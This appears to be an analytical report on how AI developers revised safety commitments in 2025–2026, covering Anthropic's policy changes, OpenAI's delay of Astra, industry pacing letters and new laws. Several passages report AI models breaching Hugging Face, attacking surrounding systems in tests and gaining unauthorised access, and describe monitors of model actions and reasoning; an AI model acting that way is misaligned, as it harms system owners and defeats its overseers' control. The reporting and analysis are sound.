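Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Later versions changed the policy in stages:

| Version | Date | Change |
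|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the commitment, but allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at the security level then coming into use |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the unilateral commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause when it thinks this appropriate |

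Some of the earlier changes had sensible reasons. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so the safety rule itself created time pressure. The timing of the May 2025 change looks worse, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it first applied the standard. The company argued that the relevant threats would come mostly from users who got around a model's safeguards, not from employees who stole the model.

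Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. Its main reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

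Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the change. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but its tests could not show whether they had crossed them. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it expected to need might also be impossible for one company to build, such as a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND considers that standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

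An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The last row of the table is not in the appendix but follows from what the appendix omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
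| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close and has weak safety measures | Nothing about delay |

The promise therefore doesn't apply in a close race against a careless rival, where models of AI races predict the greatest danger. Anthropic would answer that a pause is also least useful in such a race. Whether that is true depends on how much one company's restraint reduces the risk. In Gan's illustrative model of three racing labs, the risk of catastrophe would still fall considerably if one lab almost stopped its capability research.

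The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments with the change, and that some no longer put any weight on such promises from AI companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety", and thought its policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* warned of a cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further.

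The change is good evidence that competition affects what a developer is willing to promise, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The change is not evidence that competition had already reduced safety work, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and the company did not cancel any particular pause. Anthropic also added requirements, including a public risk report every three to six months and, for its most capable models, outside expert review of those reports.

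### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a similar but vaguer clause. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce a decision not to adopt them, or to remain more careful than its least careful rival.

xAI shows how one developer's record can affect the others' promises. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. If xAI had a highly capable model, Anthropic could hardly find strong evidence that all its rivals had strong safety measures, and its promise to match them would not apply. Such rankings depend on the criteria. The French developer Mistral, which came last, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat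 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

The clearest evidence against the crowding-out claim is that OpenAI delayed its most capable model in the summer of 2026. It did so because its models had breached Hugging Face in July, and because its tests suggested that Astra, which had no part in the breach, might have Critical cyber capability.

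| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them case by case; paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
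| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, but judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September | Released Astra, with advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new safeguards. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and its other networks. Automated monitors now check what a model does and, where possible, its reasoning. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company gave priority to safety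 and alignment research, moving it to the new environment first while much other work on Astra waited.

Before the release, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI therefore added filters, monitoring and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. In another test, which imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra did so in none.

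It is less clear that OpenAI's written rules caused the delay. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. But in August OpenAI had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Fortune (2026) also linked the pause to the framework. The episode shows either that a company slows down after an accident or that it can keep an inconvenient promise shortly before a launch, depending on whether the breach or the framework was the main cause.

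OpenAI also did less than its framework seems to require. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the stricter security rules. It could argue that it had not yet formally rated Astra Critical, or that these rules were the missing standard. Axios reported that the company was already rewriting the framework.

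The delay lasted weeks, but not everyone who could have used the extra time got it. The evaluator Apollo had a near-final version for only three days. Still, OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to wait, since it was preparing for a stock market listing and competing closely with Anthropic. Release pressure alone therefore does not explain the pause.

### Mythos and the case against a pause

Anthropic had faced a similar choice earlier in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. It released the model only to selected partners. In June its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that biological risks might soon follow. Keeping a model from most paying customers costs money, so the limited release is also evidence against the claim that developers release whatever they can as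 soon as they can. But a limited release is easier for a company than a pause, because the company can keep developing its next model.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing training in August. A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had argued that its own most capable models did not require one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. That argument is sound if the safeguards work and staff always apply them. Axios reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists further problems, including agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions and could access sensitive resources.

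Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described pacing as giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than as a delay of fixed length. By her definition, a company that already meets the standards has no reason to pause, even if another developer should. Outsiders could do little to check whether Anthropic met the standards, because most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

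### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter on the pace of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, prints the letter in full.

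The letter is useful testimony because its signers still work at the companies, unlike most public critics of AI developers. However, they are not a random sample. By one count, 546 Anthropic employees had signed, or 9.8 per cent of its staff, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and Google DeepMind. Employees also had little to fear, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

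Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could destroy humanity, objected that the letter played down the danger. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, without waiting for the federal government.

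Amodei went further than the letter a few days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face breach could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
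2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. This fits its February policy, since inspection takes away little of a company's lead, whereas slowing down alone could take away much of it. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that rivals are more likely to slow down together if they can see each other's progress, so the evaluators could also make the later steps easier. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work. It proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, but still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

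### Do shared limits protect incumbents?

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported Amodei's call, which made some observers suspicious. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" for the companies already there. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also sees commercial reasons for the idea, because spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best way to win customers. An agreement among competitors to develop more slowly could break competition law. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

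Whether a limit protects incumbents depends on its design. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on a capability measure, its follower scores 80, and both could gain 14 points a year. If a rule limits everyone to 5 points a year, the follower stays 20 points behind while the rule lasts. If the rule limits only the leader, the follower catches up in a little over two years. Requiring expensive testing from every developer would favour large companies, while requirements that apply only to the most capable models would mostly burden the companies that proposed them.

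A company can also profit from a rule that is good for the public. If pacing reduces a real danger, Anthropic's savings from it are a reason to examine the details closely, but not to reject the idea.

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement against the company on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's public share offering. *The MisAnthropic Statement* alleges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week and that the share offering raised over $81 billion.

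Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signers ranged from Nobel laureates to Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants faster AI development. Such a wide coalition is unusual, but its members are very unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Several also run technology companies.

The signers' charge that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges is correct for its promise to pause. Their claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair for the February change, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation. The accusation of racing is harder to settle. Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the field, but argues that it can also pull its rivals towards better practices. He can point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. His critics can reply that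 rivals may copy a weaker promise just as readily.

### What the law now requires

Some of these documents are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The EU also places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the simplest way for a company to show that it meets them is to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice.

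These laws do not bind all rivals equally. SB 53 imposes its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A smaller company can therefore release a dangerous model without meeting most of those duties, and California would struggle to enforce them against a Chinese developer with no business there. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, wherever it is based. They carry fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, while a violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million.

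SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it has published but lets the developer decide most of the content, so a company with lenient rules can comply as fully as one with strict rules. The developer can change the framework later by publishing the new version with a justification. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for such documents, covers the topics in the EU code and leaves placeholders for companies to fill in.

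OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their better-known policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under the EU's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach and can go beyond the law. A company may therefore find it easier to withdraw a promise made in a voluntary policy than one made in a compliance document.

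### Written reasons and actual decisions

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) bases its title's conclusion on an analysis of what the framework demands, permits and discourages. OpenAI's decision process gives this conclusion some support, since the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. But the framework can still influence people without guaranteeing anything, and OpenAI did slow Astra down after its tests pointed to a Critical risk.

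The reasons companies publish should be read with similar caution. Anthropic's explanation that it could not keep its promise alone is believable, because the admission was embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety. But the explanation was also more flattering than saying a pause would cost too much revenue, and both reasons may have played a part.

Outsiders would learn more from records of individual decisions than from the policies. Anthropic (2026) disclosed a few failures to follow its first policy, including finishing one round of tests three days late. Under the 2026 version, an outside reviewer should check roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If OpenAI published these records with its leaders'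 final decisions, outsiders could see how often the leaders overruled the group, and whether they did so more often when a rival was about to launch.
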